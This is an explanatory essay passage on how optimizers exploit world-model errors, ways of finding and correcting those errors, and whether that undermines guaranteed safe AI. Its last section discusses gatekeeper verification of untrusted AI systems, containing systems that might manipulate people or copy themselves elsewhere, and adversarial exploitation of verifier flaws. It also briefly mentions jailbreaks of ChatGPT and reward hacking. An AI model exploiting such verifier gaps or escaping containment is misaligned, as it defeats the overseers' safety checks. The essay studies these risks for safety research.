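Limiting the search does not remove a model's errors. Developers can also look for the errors by running an optimizer whose score is the size of the model's mistake. This is called falsification of a world model. The optimizer searches for states and actions where the prediction differs most from reality, or from a more detailed simulator standing in for it. In the care home, the staff would time the robot on one leg of its route after another, looking for the leg where the map is most inaccurate, until they reached the fire door.

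When errors are measured by total variation distance, the model's largest error is δ, the worst-case error in the simulation lemma. Finding an error of 0.2 proves that δ is at least 0.2, but a certificate needs an upper bound on δ, which only an exhaustive search can provide.

### Failures of the controller and errors in the model

Engineers more often search for a controller's failures in a simulator they assume is accurate. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) examined a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. A learning algorithm chose the random events in each simulated encounter, such as how the pilots turned, and received a higher reward when a likely series of events brought the aircraft together. It found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters. These are failures of ACAS X only if real aircraft and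 pilots behave like the simulated ones, which the search did not test.

A similar search in the care home might vary the robot's load and starting point to look for a trip that takes over 20 minutes on the map. It would never find the fire door problem, because every trip it examined would use the map's figure of 3 minutes.

Optimizers have found simulator errors by accident, as in the hide-and-seek example that Dharna and colleagues describe. *ICSFuzz* (2024) searches for them deliberately, looking for crashes that CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, fails to register. A driving policy trained in CARLA could get a good safety score by crashing in ways the simulator misses. If someone can reproduce an error, it is real regardless of how the search found it. The program found 10 to 20 times as many of these crashes as a tool built for testing driving software, and CARLA's developer confirmed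 all of them.

### Running the search

The tester first needs a discrepancy measure, a number for how far the prediction was from what happened. Chance makes this difficult to measure. In the square where the robot moves east with probability 0.6, even a perfect model's simulated move differs from the real one 48 percent of the time. An adversary rewarded for such differences would seek out randomness instead of wrong predictions, so the tester should repeat each trial and compare frequencies. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* reports that some simulators give different results on repeated runs, which also complicates the measurement.

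*Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) sets a strict standard for comparing random systems. Two systems conform if their outputs stay within a distance ε of each other with at least a stated probability, even on the worst input.

The adversary that searches for the model's errors can be an evolutionary search, a learning algorithm or a planner. For neural networks, *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) uses gradients to find the small changes to a state or action that most increase the prediction error. A tester who has only recordings doesn't know the true outcome of an altered action, and so can only suspect an error until someone tries the action.

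The easiest way to find a model's errors is often to run the planner that will use it. In the thousand-plan example, the plan it ranks highest is nearly always one of the ten badly predicted ones, so trying out that plan would expose a large error.

The tester then checks each apparent error again in reality, to rule out a faulty sensor or a slipping wheel, and ranks the confirmed errors by their effect on the safety claim. Suppose the claim is that the trip by the back corridor, which takes 18 minutes on the map, takes less than 20. The 3-minute error at the fire door brings the trip to 21 minutes, so the claim is false. A 5-minute error on a route the robot doesn't use has no effect on the claim, and neither does a leg that is faster than the map shows. But if the planner may still choose another route, any error that makes a route look faster than it is could matter.

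### Adapting tools that test controllers

Many testing tools start from a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "the robot always stays half a meter from people." The tool calculates the margin by which a simulated run meets the requirement, then searches for inputs that push this margin below zero. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) uses such a tool to compare a model with the real system, or a simple model with a detailed one. The requirement is that the two outputs stay within a distance ε of each other, allowing for a time difference of up to τ, so any input that violates it is one on which the two systems disagree.

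The time allowance matters because a robot that moves at 1 meter per second and starts half a second late will be half a meter from its predicted position, even if it follows the predicted path exactly. Abbas and colleagues also explain that checking whether the real system meets the same requirements as the model isn't enough, because written requirements leave out much of a complex system's behavior. Comparing the system with the model directly can reveal differences there too.

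Adaptive stress testing needs a different change. Lee and colleagues have a version that runs two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with the older system it was meant to replace. Both receive the same random numbers, and the reward is highest when the aircraft nearly collide in the first simulator but stay far apart in the second. To test a world model, an engineer could instead run the same controller in a detailed simulator and in the model, and search for accidents that happen in the detailed simulator but not in the model. The two simulators may use random numbers differently, so the engineer would have to feed them the same gusts and turns directly.

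Lee and colleagues also reward likely events, which makes sense for weather and other pilots but less so for the agent's own actions, because an optimizer can choose an action that nobody has ever taken.

Detailed simulators are slow, so some methods do most of the searching in a faster one. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, find failures in a simple simulator and then adapt them to a detailed one. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, use an algorithm to choose the simulator for each test. Both methods avoid many slow runs when searching for controller failures. They would avoid fewer when searching for model errors, because every comparison with the detailed simulator requires running it at least once.

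### An adversary in Minecraft

Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, ran a search of this kind on a 1.3-billion-parameter Minecraft world model trained on recordings of people looking for caves. The adversary started as a network that imitates human players. It played the real game while the world model predicted the video for the same actions. Its reward increased with the difference between the predicted and real video, in content and on-screen motion. A penalty on KL divergence kept its play close to the original imitator's.

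On 384 of the runs by six adversaries trained with different settings, the original world model's average error was 0.83, compared with 0.56 on held-out recordings of people looking for caves. Some of this gap may come from selection, because the program ranked stored runs by error. The adversaries also found 27 action combinations that appeared neither in the human data nor in a comparison run with the unmodified imitator.

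The adversary with the weakest penalty kept the prediction error high by swinging the camera around at about twice the speed of the others, and it contributed none of the 27 combinations. Güzel and colleagues call this behavior reward hacking, because retraining the model on such runs helped little elsewhere. Still, the model was wrong about fast camera movements. Those errors hardly matter for a policy that plays like a person, but a planner free to move the camera as it likes could exploit them. A tester who keeps the adversary close to human behavior should therefore expect to miss errors that a less restricted optimizer can find. The results come from a single run of each setting.

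### What a clean result shows

Suppose a tester tries 3,000 random cases and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.001, so the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. After n tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a million safe miles without intervention would show that a self-driving car probably fails less than once in a million miles. At 95 percent confidence, the upper limit is about three failures in a million miles.

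This limit holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of how the distribution can change, in which human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to the cars. An optimizer changes the distribution much more. If the new policy visits some states 1,000 times as often as the tests did, a failure rate of 0.1 percent in testing could become 100 percent in use.

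Suppose a model's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1 for most plans but 10 for one plan in 10,000, and any error larger than 5 in either direction counts as a failure. A tester who tries 3,000 random plans will find no failures 83 percent of the time. An optimizer that compares a million plans will have about 100 of the badly predicted ones to choose from, and it will almost certainly pick one of them and overrate it by about 25.

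An adversarial search is a harder test, but if it finds no errors, that is evidence only that searches no stronger than the tester's would also find none. With the same plans, a tester who compares 1,000 and tries out the highest-scoring one will get a well-predicted plan about 96 percent of the time, but the optimizer that compares a million will still go wrong. Lee and colleagues likewise note that in the 82 encounters where they found no near-collision, either none was possible or the search missed it.

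With a learned world model, a tester who stops the search early can greatly overestimate how well a longer search will do. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) gave a planner 148 problems in which it had to move through a door between two rooms. The planner revised its plan in rounds, and the team executed the plan after each round. The plans worked on 56 percent of problems after 11 rounds, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60. The world model's predicted results kept improving through round 30, even though fewer plans worked then than after round 11.

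The kind of search matters as well as its length. On the same task with a different world model, one common planner's final plans failed on 14 percent of the problems that its earlier plans had solved, and another's failed on 32 percent. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost at least 14 percent of solved problems this way and the other six lost at most 8 percent, so the losses were small for some models. The model's own predictions didn't reliably indicate which plans would fail. In the two-room task, however, the failures revealed a flaw in the training data, because the bad plans exploited position labels that didn't match the images.

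A developer can follow the same procedure with the planner and computing budget intended for real use, and repeat it whenever either changes. This is harder when other people will search for the errors. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of testing.

### When the truth is dangerous or expensive to find

Testing a world model requires comparing its predictions with true outcomes, but the most important outcomes are often unsafe to produce. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), developers limit flight tests to a small number of encounters in which the aircraft can stay safely apart throughout. The tests therefore provide the least evidence about near-collisions. A detailed simulator can fill in some of the missing cases, but it may share the model's errors.

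Records of past events can also reveal a model's errors, although they can mislead. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, those who received it may do worse than those who didn't, even if the drug helps. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) shows that such records can prove a simulator wrong, but even an unlimited number of them cannot certify it without further assumptions, such as that doctors chose treatments at random.

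Suppose 60 percent of a group of patients got a treatment and then had an average heart rate of 90. The others might have had any rate from 60 to 120 if they had been treated. If everyone had been treated, the average would have been between 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 and 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 120 = 102. A simulator that predicts an average of 110 with everyone treated is wrong, however the doctors chose whom to treat.

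Cornish and colleagues used bounds like these to test Pulse, a simulator of human physiology, against the records of 11,677 intensive care patients with sepsis. They tested 1,442 hypotheses that would all be true if Pulse were correct. After allowing for the number of tests, they rejected 24 of the 94 hypotheses about chloride in the blood and 21 of the 94 about sodium. Pulse consistently underestimated chloride and overestimated sodium. The method needs no new experiments on patients, but it can miss large errors when few patients received the treatment being studied, because the bounds are very wide.

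### Searching every case

For small models, a search can cover every possible input, so finding no error proves that there is none. *Neural Abstractions* (2023) uses a general-purpose solver that either returns a state where a neural network's error exceeds a chosen limit ε or proves that no such state exists. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method. It divides the range of possible states into boxes and, within each box, replaces the true equations with a linear approximation and a bound on its error. A verifier then searches the box for a point where the network's error might exceed ε, and certifies the box if there is none. Otherwise, the program checks the point against the true equations, and either records a real error or splits the box and tries again.

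This took 95 seconds for a spacecraft model with seven variables. The older approach failed to finish within an hour on eight of the ten larger networks compared, including the spacecraft model.

In another test, a network predicted the next 50 states of a simple system with a mean squared error of 0.002. In under three minutes, the search still found 29 places where the error exceeded the limit of 0.1, and it certified that the error stayed within that limit across 99.03 percent of the range. No optimizer can find a larger error in the certified part. Engineers can keep the system there and treat the remaining error as a disturbance of up to 0.1 in any direction, which makes the model a sound overapproximation of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues want.

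Computing time rises quickly with size. Mathiesen and colleagues needed 89 hours to compare a large network with a compressed copy, although both modeled a system with only three variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives 10 million boxes for seven variables and 10⁶⁴ for the 64 numbers that described one frame in the Doom world model. The method needs fewer boxes because it splits only where the equations curve, but nobody has equations for most of what a camera records. The proof also compares the network with equations or with another model. For a physical robot, an engineer would first have to justify limits on how the robot can move, and any mistake in those limits would carry over to the certificate.

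## Correcting errors by collecting new data

A plan that fails in reality shows developers where the model was wrong. They can find the best policy in the model, try it in the world, add the observations to the data, refit the model and repeat. In the care home, the planner predicts 18 minutes for the back corridor, but the first trip takes 21. The robot's log shows that the fire door leg took 6 minutes instead of 3, so the staff correct the map. The planner then picks the main corridor, and the trip takes the predicted 19 minutes.

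Unlike a deliberate search for errors before deployment, the loop tries only policies that the developers hope to use.

### Why the optimized policy finds the errors that matter

In the staff's log of ordinary trips, one step in 1,000 goes through the fire door. At five steps per trip, they would time the door about once every 200 trips on average. If they followed the optimized policy, they would time it on the first trip, because the error at the door made that route look best.

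Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a proof. Their loop starts with a teacher who demonstrates the task, such as a pilot flying a helicopter. It ends when the optimized policy does about as well in the world as the teacher did. Suppose the demonstrations have made the model accurate about the teacher's policy π_E, but the optimized policy π does worse than the teacher in the world. Then

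J_T'(π) ≥ J_T'(π_E) ≈ J_T(π_E) > J_T(π).

The first step holds because the optimizer could have chosen π_E. The model therefore overestimates the value of π. By the simulation lemma, this can happen only if π has a substantial chance of visiting states and actions that the model predicts badly, so trying π tends to produce data that helps correct those predictions. With finitely many states and actions, repeating this process eventually removes such errors.

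Correcting the model this way can take a long time in the worst case. Suppose there are 100 states with two actions each, the model needs 50 observations of each state-action pair, and a failed trial has a 10 percent chance of reaching a badly predicted pair. Collecting all 10,000 observations could then take about 100,000 trials.

Recent robot experiments show the same benefit from a policy's own data. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a video model of a robot arm on expert demonstrations and replayed recorded actions in it. The model showed success for 11 of 20 attempts that had failed in reality. After they added the robot policy's own attempts to the training data, the model showed success for only 1 of those 20, but the number of real successes it missed rose from 2 to 4 out of 30. The second model was trained on more data as well as different data, so the comparison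 doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### DAgger and its guarantees

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer in a kart racing game by imitating a human player. Training on more of the human's laps did not help, because the laps were too similar to show how to recover from a mistake. With their algorithm, DAgger, the program drives instead, and the human gives the right steering for each situation it gets into. The program is then retrained on these answers and all the earlier data. With about one lap of data per round, it almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds, and never after 15.

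In theory, the difference arises because one mistake can take a program somewhere unfamiliar, where it may keep failing until the end. Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visits, and the loss per step is at most 1. Over n steps, the extra loss can then reach n²ε. If ε is instead the probability of a mistake in the situations the program itself visits, the extra loss is at most unε, where u is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over afterward. For n = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 3, the two bounds are 10 and 0.3. But if a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as n, which makes the two bounds equal.

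DAgger needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to un, even with unlimited data in each round. Its guarantee also requires that at least one policy the program could learn does well on all the pooled data.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method from imitation to world models. In each round, half the new data come from the current optimized policy and half from a fixed exploration source, such as an expert's flights. Let m be the model's average error on its training data, measured as total variation distance. Let C* be the largest density ratio between the best policy and the exploration data, and Ĉ the same ratio for the policy the planner chose. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a planner that finds the model's optimum, the shortfall from the best policy is at most

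(Ĉ + C*) γm / (1 − γ)² with data collected once, and

2C* γm / (1 − γ)² with the loop.

The loop removes Ĉ because half of each round's data come from the current policy, so no state-action pair is more than twice as frequent under that policy as in the round's data. With γ = 0.9, m = 0.0001, C* = 5 and Ĉ = 1,000, the first bound is about 9 out of a possible 10, and the second is 0.09.

In the second bound, m is an average over all rounds, and each model is evaluated on data from a policy that the planner chose after that model was fitted. Ross and Bagnell's proof therefore requires a *no-regret* learning algorithm, one whose average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The gap between the two errors typically shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Such algorithms exist for many simple models,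 including linear ones, but the proof doesn't automatically cover neural networks. The bound applies to the best policy found in any round, or to one picked at random, but not necessarily to the last one.

One of the candidate models must fit the pooled data well, though none has to match the true world exactly. Suppose the fire door leg takes 6 minutes by day and 3 at night. A map with a single time for each leg will be wrong by day, at night or both, however many trips the robot makes. Ross and Bagnell guarantee only that the loop either finds a good policy or shows that no available model has a low error on the data. In the second case, the developers need a better kind of model.

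Keeping half the data from exploration also matters in practice. Abbeel and Ng's version uses the demonstrations only at the start, so data from later policies can eventually outweigh them. In a simulated helicopter test, that version improved and then stalled. The half-and-half version eventually hovered better than the expert controller, even when the controls acted one step late, a delay its linear models could not represent.

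### Optimism about unknown actions

The loop corrects the model's estimates of options it overrates, but it can leave underrated options uncorrected. Suppose the care home's third route is mapped at 22 minutes but really takes 17. Once the planner has settled on the main corridor at 19 minutes, it doesn't try the third route because the map shows it as slower. The prediction of 19 minutes is right, so a certificate based on it would be true, but the robot never learns that the third route is faster.

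An optimistic planner, unlike a pessimistic one, gives uncertain options a high score. In *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), every action starts out "unknown", and the planner assumes that it leads to the highest possible reward forever. After trying an action enough times, the planner replaces this assumption with what it has observed. The resulting model hardly ever underrates a policy by much. If the chosen policy stays among known actions, the model's prediction is accurate and the policy is nearly optimal. Otherwise, the policy soon reaches an unknown action, and the planner learns from the result.

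Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that this takes a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem, but that number can be enormous. With eight states, a ten-step horizon, rewards of up to 1 and a tolerance of 0.05 on each side of the average reward (0.1 in their formula), their threshold is more than 30 billion tries of each action. A practical threshold would have to be far lower, and the proof would not cover it.

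R-max would find the 17-minute route, but it would also send the robot down the stairs to learn the outcome. Abbeel and Ng object to this kind of exploration for helicopters and chemical plants. Their helicopter first crashed when a human pilot, exploring its limits, pushed the control sticks to their extremes and the rotor head broke apart in the air. They argue that policies designed to perform well are usually gentler, and report that none of the dozens they had flown jerked the helicopter around like that.

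### Asking which prediction looks realistic

Real trials may be too dangerous even for policies meant to perform well. RENEW, a method Bhamidipaty and colleagues introduced in July 2026, repairs a model without such trials. People would compare pairs of events the model generates and say which is more physically realistic. The question has to be about realism because people asked to choose the better path might prefer one that takes a shortcut through a wall.

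RENEW uses the model's probabilities to predict which of two outcomes a person will prefer. If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a move through a wall and 0.3 to stopping at the wall, the predicted chance that the person prefers the move through the wall is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or two thirds. If the person picks stopping at the wall, training shifts the probabilities toward that outcome. RENEW mostly selects questions about states where several models disagree, and it updates this selection after each round.

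On 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 targeted labels, collected in three rounds, raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. The same number of untargeted labels raised it to 93.2 percent. In the Sokoban puzzle, targeted labels cut the model's average error from 0.038 to 0.026, whereas untargeted ones made the model worse. But in two control tasks with continuous states, untargeted labels did better in one of the two settings tested.

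In these experiments, a program that knew the true outcome supplied every label without mistakes, and no people took part. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also report only prediction error and uncertainty, not the results of optimizing policies again in the repaired models, so it is unclear how much exploitation the repair prevented. In a maze with 400 combinations of position and move, a model with 97.2 percent accuracy would get about 11 wrong, and a planner may need only one error that lets it move through a wall to exploit the model.

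Labels also carry much less information than observations. For learning a model from scratch, around a million labels were as useful as 1,000 observed moves. People can easily reject a robot that passes through a wall, but a fire door leg that takes 3 minutes looks as realistic as one that takes 6. RENEW is intended for obvious violations of physics, so it could miss an error in how long a leg takes.

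### How many rounds are enough

Each repair moves the optimum to the next error, as happened with the twice-patched carbon model and the hide-and-seek agents. In the thousand-plan example, suppose the planner tries its top-scoring plan, learns that it is worth zero and moves on to the next. On average, about four of the ten badly predicted plans score above the other 990, so about four trials remove the worst errors. The ordinary optimizer's curse still leaves the next plan overrated by about 3. If the developers stop once a prediction is within 1 of the real result, they need about 160 trials.

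With a million plans, about 3,100 badly predicted plans come first. The loop is much faster if the model generalizes. If all ten bad predictions in the smaller example involve wet floors, one trial might provide enough data to correct them all.

Published projects have used between none and 100 rounds.

| Task | Tested in | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter flips and rolls | Reality | 0 | The first model was good enough |
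| Helicopter funnels (steep sideways circles) | Reality | 2 | Maneuvers succeeded |
| Five robot-arm tasks | Reality | 2 | Success rate up 39.2 percentage points |
| Placing a cup and pushing a cube | Reality | 2 | Success rates up 36.7 and 26.6 points |
| Kart racing | Game | 15 | No more falls |
| Helicopter hovering | Simulator | 50 to 100 | Better than the expert controller |

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues never needed more than three rounds of data collection with a real helicopter. They had a skilled pilot's data and a model built on the physics of flight, so they started with much less to correct. They also stopped once the helicopter flew the maneuver successfully, which doesn't require accurate predictions.

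The robot-arm figures show how long the experiments lasted, not how many rounds the tasks needed. Guo and colleagues used 50 real attempts per type of task in each round, and the imagined attempts accounted for 11.6 points of the gain. The cup and cube results come from *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which updates the model because each new policy makes different mistakes. Its second round still added about 13 points on average. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reproduced Guo and colleagues' loop in a simulator and found predictions that did not match what the same actions really did, so it screens imagined attempts before training on them. *Rollback* (2026) argues that existing methods, including some that update their models with real data, struggle to improve steadily.

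If the goal is to certify safety, the loop can stop only when optimized policies perform as well in the world as the model predicts. The final check must use new trials, to avoid the optimizer's curse, and the same optimizer that developers will use in practice.

### Trials that cannot be repeated

New data reveal an error only after a policy has run into it, so the first trial must be survivable. A teacher's demonstration helps by making the model accurate around behavior known to be safe. The learned safety filter that Frauenknecht and colleagues describe can also protect early trials, and it allows a wider range of behavior as new data shrink the region where the model is uncertain. This is a useful compromise between pessimism and exploration, but the filter can still miss a danger where the model is wrong and its uncertainty is low.

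A short series of trials will probably include no rare accidents, so the developers may stop the loop before correcting the model's errors about them.

The loop works well in games because a player can restart after every failure. It works almost as well in many robot tasks, where someone can put the cup back on the table or replace a broken part. The theory also depends on being able to recover from failure. DAgger's advantage requires mistakes that an expert could recover from, and Brafman and Tennenholtz consider their results mainly interesting where every state can be reached from every other. The loop doesn't suit dams, because if the designers' model underestimates the largest flood, they would learn of the error from the flood that destroys the dam.

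## Does optimization pressure defeat guaranteed safe AI?

Model exploitation suggests an argument against certifying powerful AI systems relative to a world model. It has four premises:

1. Every usable world model has errors.
2. The search for a policy that passes the verifier is an optimizer.
3. A strong enough search finds policies that pass only because of an error.
4. Some of those policies are dangerous.

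If all four are true, certificates become less trustworthy as AI systems get better at searching. The argument works well against a world model that makes a single best guess about everything, but it fails against one that allows every outcome that can occur, because a policy that meets its specification in all those outcomes also meets it in the one that does occur. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether people can build such models for the tasks they want powerful AI to do.

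### Wrong models and loose models

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that guarantees can only concern simplified and uncertain representations of the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the software would run as designed, but not that the craft would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software.

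In her reply to Dickson and other critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann accepts that no model of the world is exact. An inexact model can still be true, however, if it predicts only a range that includes the actual outcome, as a sound overapproximation does. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45.

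The care home's map could list the middle leg of the back corridor as taking between 2 and 7 minutes, because nobody has timed the fire door. The whole trip by that corridor would then be listed as 17 to 22 minutes, a range that includes the real time of 21 minutes. The verifier cannot certify that route for a 20-minute limit, so it certifies the main corridor, which takes 19 minutes. Searching longer does not help an optimizer exploit the fire door, because the verifier always counts that leg as 7 minutes. An optimizer could break a certificate for this map only if a real time fell outside its listed range, for example because someone locks the door at night.

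Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal condition for soundness. The model may group many real states into one coarse state, but whenever the real system can move from one state to another, the model must allow a move between the corresponding coarse states. The model can also allow any number of moves that never happen in reality, but omitting even one real move can make a certificate false.

### Sets of probability distributions

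Ranges alone are too cautious when part of the uncertainty is chance. Suppose a delivery is late if the robot's motor stalls or the fire door is closed. Engineers have measured stalls on 5 percent of trips. Nobody has counted closed doors, but the staff are sure that the figure is between 10 and 30 percent. Each figure in that range gives a different probability distribution over outcomes, and the world model is the set of all these distributions. If stalls and closed doors are independent, the chance of a late delivery is between

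1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 14.5 percent and 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 = 33.5 percent.

The verifier can certify that at most 33.5 percent of deliveries will be late. This bound holds whether the door is closed on 12 percent of trips or 29 percent, and even if the figure changes from day to day within the range. A model with a single guess of 20 percent would predict that 24 percent of deliveries will be late, which is more precise but may be false. A model with no probabilities would have to allow for a stall on every trip, so the verifier could certify nothing.

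Supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope to make this work for much larger models. For every harmful plan, at least one distribution in the set should predict the harm, so the plan fails the check. The set must also be narrow enough for useful plans to pass.

A set can exclude reality even when every range in it is correct. If the motor stalls only on trips when the door is open, up to 30 + 5 = 35 percent of deliveries can be late, which exceeds the certified figure. The error in this model is the assumption that stalls and closed doors are independent. An optimizer could exploit it without intending to deceive, for example with a policy that drives the motor harder whenever the door is open. Modelers can avoid the error only if they notice the assumption. They can then allow any relationship between the two events, which raises the certified figure to 35 percent.

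Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, and later gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He doubts that sound models of this kind can yield useful conclusions. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he calls the claim that they are feasible "risible" and asks for a demonstration. He supports runtime monitors but says they would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. This last objection is weaker, because the certificate covers only what happens inside the set, and a monitor can detect signs that reality has moved outside it. Still, anyone who plans to use a monitor accepts that the set may be unsound.

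### What it takes to pass the verifier

In the same discussion, Steve Omohundro, a coauthor of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, describes a design in which an untrusted AI system must produce both a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. A small program called a gatekeeper checks the proof and lets the solution take effect only if the proof is valid. The untrusted system is therefore an optimizer, because it searches for something that passes. If the specification can be fully satisfied, the search can stop, but on a hard task it may have to reject a huge number of candidates first. That search can also exploit flaws in the theorem, because any difference between the formal statement and what people meant by it is another way to pass.

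The share of verified policies that don't actually meet the specification depends on how hard it is to meet. Suppose errors in the world model let 0.1 percent of candidate policies pass verification without meeting the specification. If half of all candidates meet it, only about 0.2 percent of those that pass are false passes. If just 0.01 percent meet it, about 91 percent are. This happens even when the search tries candidates at random, and a search that favors high predicted performance can produce a larger share of false passes.

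These figures are invented. The inevitability theorem does not provide real ones, because it does not show that the model misranks any certified policy.

In reply, Ammann suggests limiting the AI system's choice. If the gatekeeper also requires a proof that the solution is the only correct one, the system can only give that answer or decline. This protects against a system that hides something harmful in its choice among valid answers, but not against errors in the model. For example, there is only one fastest route on the original map, and it goes through the fire door.

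### The error rate of the chosen policy

For errors that remain, Dalrymple and colleagues give (1 − ε)ⁿ as a lower bound on the probability of completing n steps without an error, where ε is the chance of an error at each step. If ε is 0.001, the bound guarantees only a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. Raising that to 99 percent would require an ε of about 0.00001.

The formula holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step, given that no earlier step has gone wrong. If ε is only the overall error rate for each step, the errors at different steps could all occur on different runs, so the guaranteed probability is only 1 − nε, which is zero in this example.

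The bound can also be too pessimistic. It counts every wrong prediction as a violation, although many are harmless. Some errors also do not accumulate. If the only doubt is a 0.1 percent chance that the engineers have used the wrong law of friction, the model is right throughout with 99.9 percent probability, however many steps the policy takes.

The larger difficulty is finding ε for the policy that the search selected. Tests on typical policies might support an ε of 0.001. If the selected policy visits badly predicted states ten times as often, its ε could be 0.01, and the bound over 1,000 steps would fall from 37 percent to 0.004 percent. A sound set of models avoids this problem, because soundness covers every policy the search could select, but the developers may still be unsure whether the set is sound.

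Dickson expects guarantees to be possible only for short periods. Ammann replies that these would still be useful, since operators could verify the system again at the end of each period and shut it down if it failed. With ε = 0.001, a certificate for ten steps holds with 99 percent probability. Over a hundred such periods in a row, the probability that every certificate holds falls back to 37 percent, so short certificates help only if operators can detect an error between periods, before it has done permanent harm.

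### Ordinary optimizers and adversaries

Many exploited errors are harmless. The fire door makes a delivery late, and a robot that fails to stack a dish can try again. Suppose a model has 1,000 errors that a search could exploit, and ten of them conceal a serious hazard. An optimizer that selects only for speed, and is equally likely to exploit any of the errors, will exploit a dangerous one 1 percent of the time. An adversary that is trying to cause harm and can recognize those ten will choose one every time.

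Some people think that safety properties do not need to withstand an adversary if the AI system is not adversarial. They think developers should focus on building systems that do not look for loopholes. This is reasonable for a route planner, but even a harmless objective can lead a planner into danger when speed and safety conflict.

It is a poor defense of guaranteed safe AI, because supporters intend the approach for systems they do not trust. Ammann's reply describes it as a way to contain AI systems that might manipulate people or copy themselves to other computers, while still getting useful work from them. The reply also limits the approach to systems that are not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A system that could do this might find a plan that works by a process the modelers had never heard of, and no set of models they wrote would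 include that process.

Learned components create an easier target. Dalrymple and colleagues allow logical specifications to use neural networks to recognize human concepts. For example, a rule that a robot must stay away from people might depend on a network that detects people. FAR AI, a research organization, has raised this problem for AI systems that developers use to train or check another system. If such a helper has weaknesses, optimizing the main system against it will tend to find them. Adversarial examples in image classifiers show that such weaknesses are common.

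Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world cannot be too complex to model with sufficient accuracy, because an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be able to predict the results. But the system needs accurate predictions only for its own plan, while the verifier needs a model that is sound for every plan it might approve. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

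Their other, stronger answer is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so people can challenge them.

### Machines, crowds and individual people

Software is the most favorable domain for verification, because a programmer can say exactly what each instruction does. Between 2012 and 2017, a program run by the US defense research agency DARPA built formally verified flight software for aircraft including a crewed helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), argues that a proof can leave no vulnerabilities for such attackers to find.

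The claim covers only attacks that send data to running code. It excludes tricking employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as a chip's power use. By an estimate ARIA cites, attacks within its narrow definition account for 30 to 40 percent of the total cost of cyberattacks, so most of the cost comes from attacks outside the model. Hardware can also behave in ways the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware they run on.

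Physical systems with well-understood mechanisms come next. In the reply, Ammann considers electrical grids and supply chains good candidates, but expects difficulty where the outcome depends on individual people whose behavior doesn't average out. Suppose 10,000 homes each have a 2-kilowatt heater that is on half the time, independently of the others. Total demand averages 10,000 kilowatts with a standard deviation of only 100, so it almost never exceeds 10,500. But if an optimizer lowers the price of electricity at six in the evening and every heater switches on, demand reaches 20,000 kilowatts. The original estimate fails because it depended on the homes acting independently, and the optimizer's own policy made them act together.

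For individuals, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the world model list a set of possible behaviors and that the verifier check all of them. This can work when the danger is physical. Suppose the care home robot must come to a complete stop before anyone can touch it, and people may walk in any direction at up to 2 meters per second. If the robot is moving at 1 meter per second and brakes steadily to a stop within 1 meter, stopping takes 2 seconds. A person can cover 4 meters in that time, so the robot must start braking when anyone comes within 5 meters. At 0.2 meters per second, with the same brakes, it needs only about 0.84 meters of clearance. The guarantee is sound, but the robot has to move very slowly in a busy corridor.

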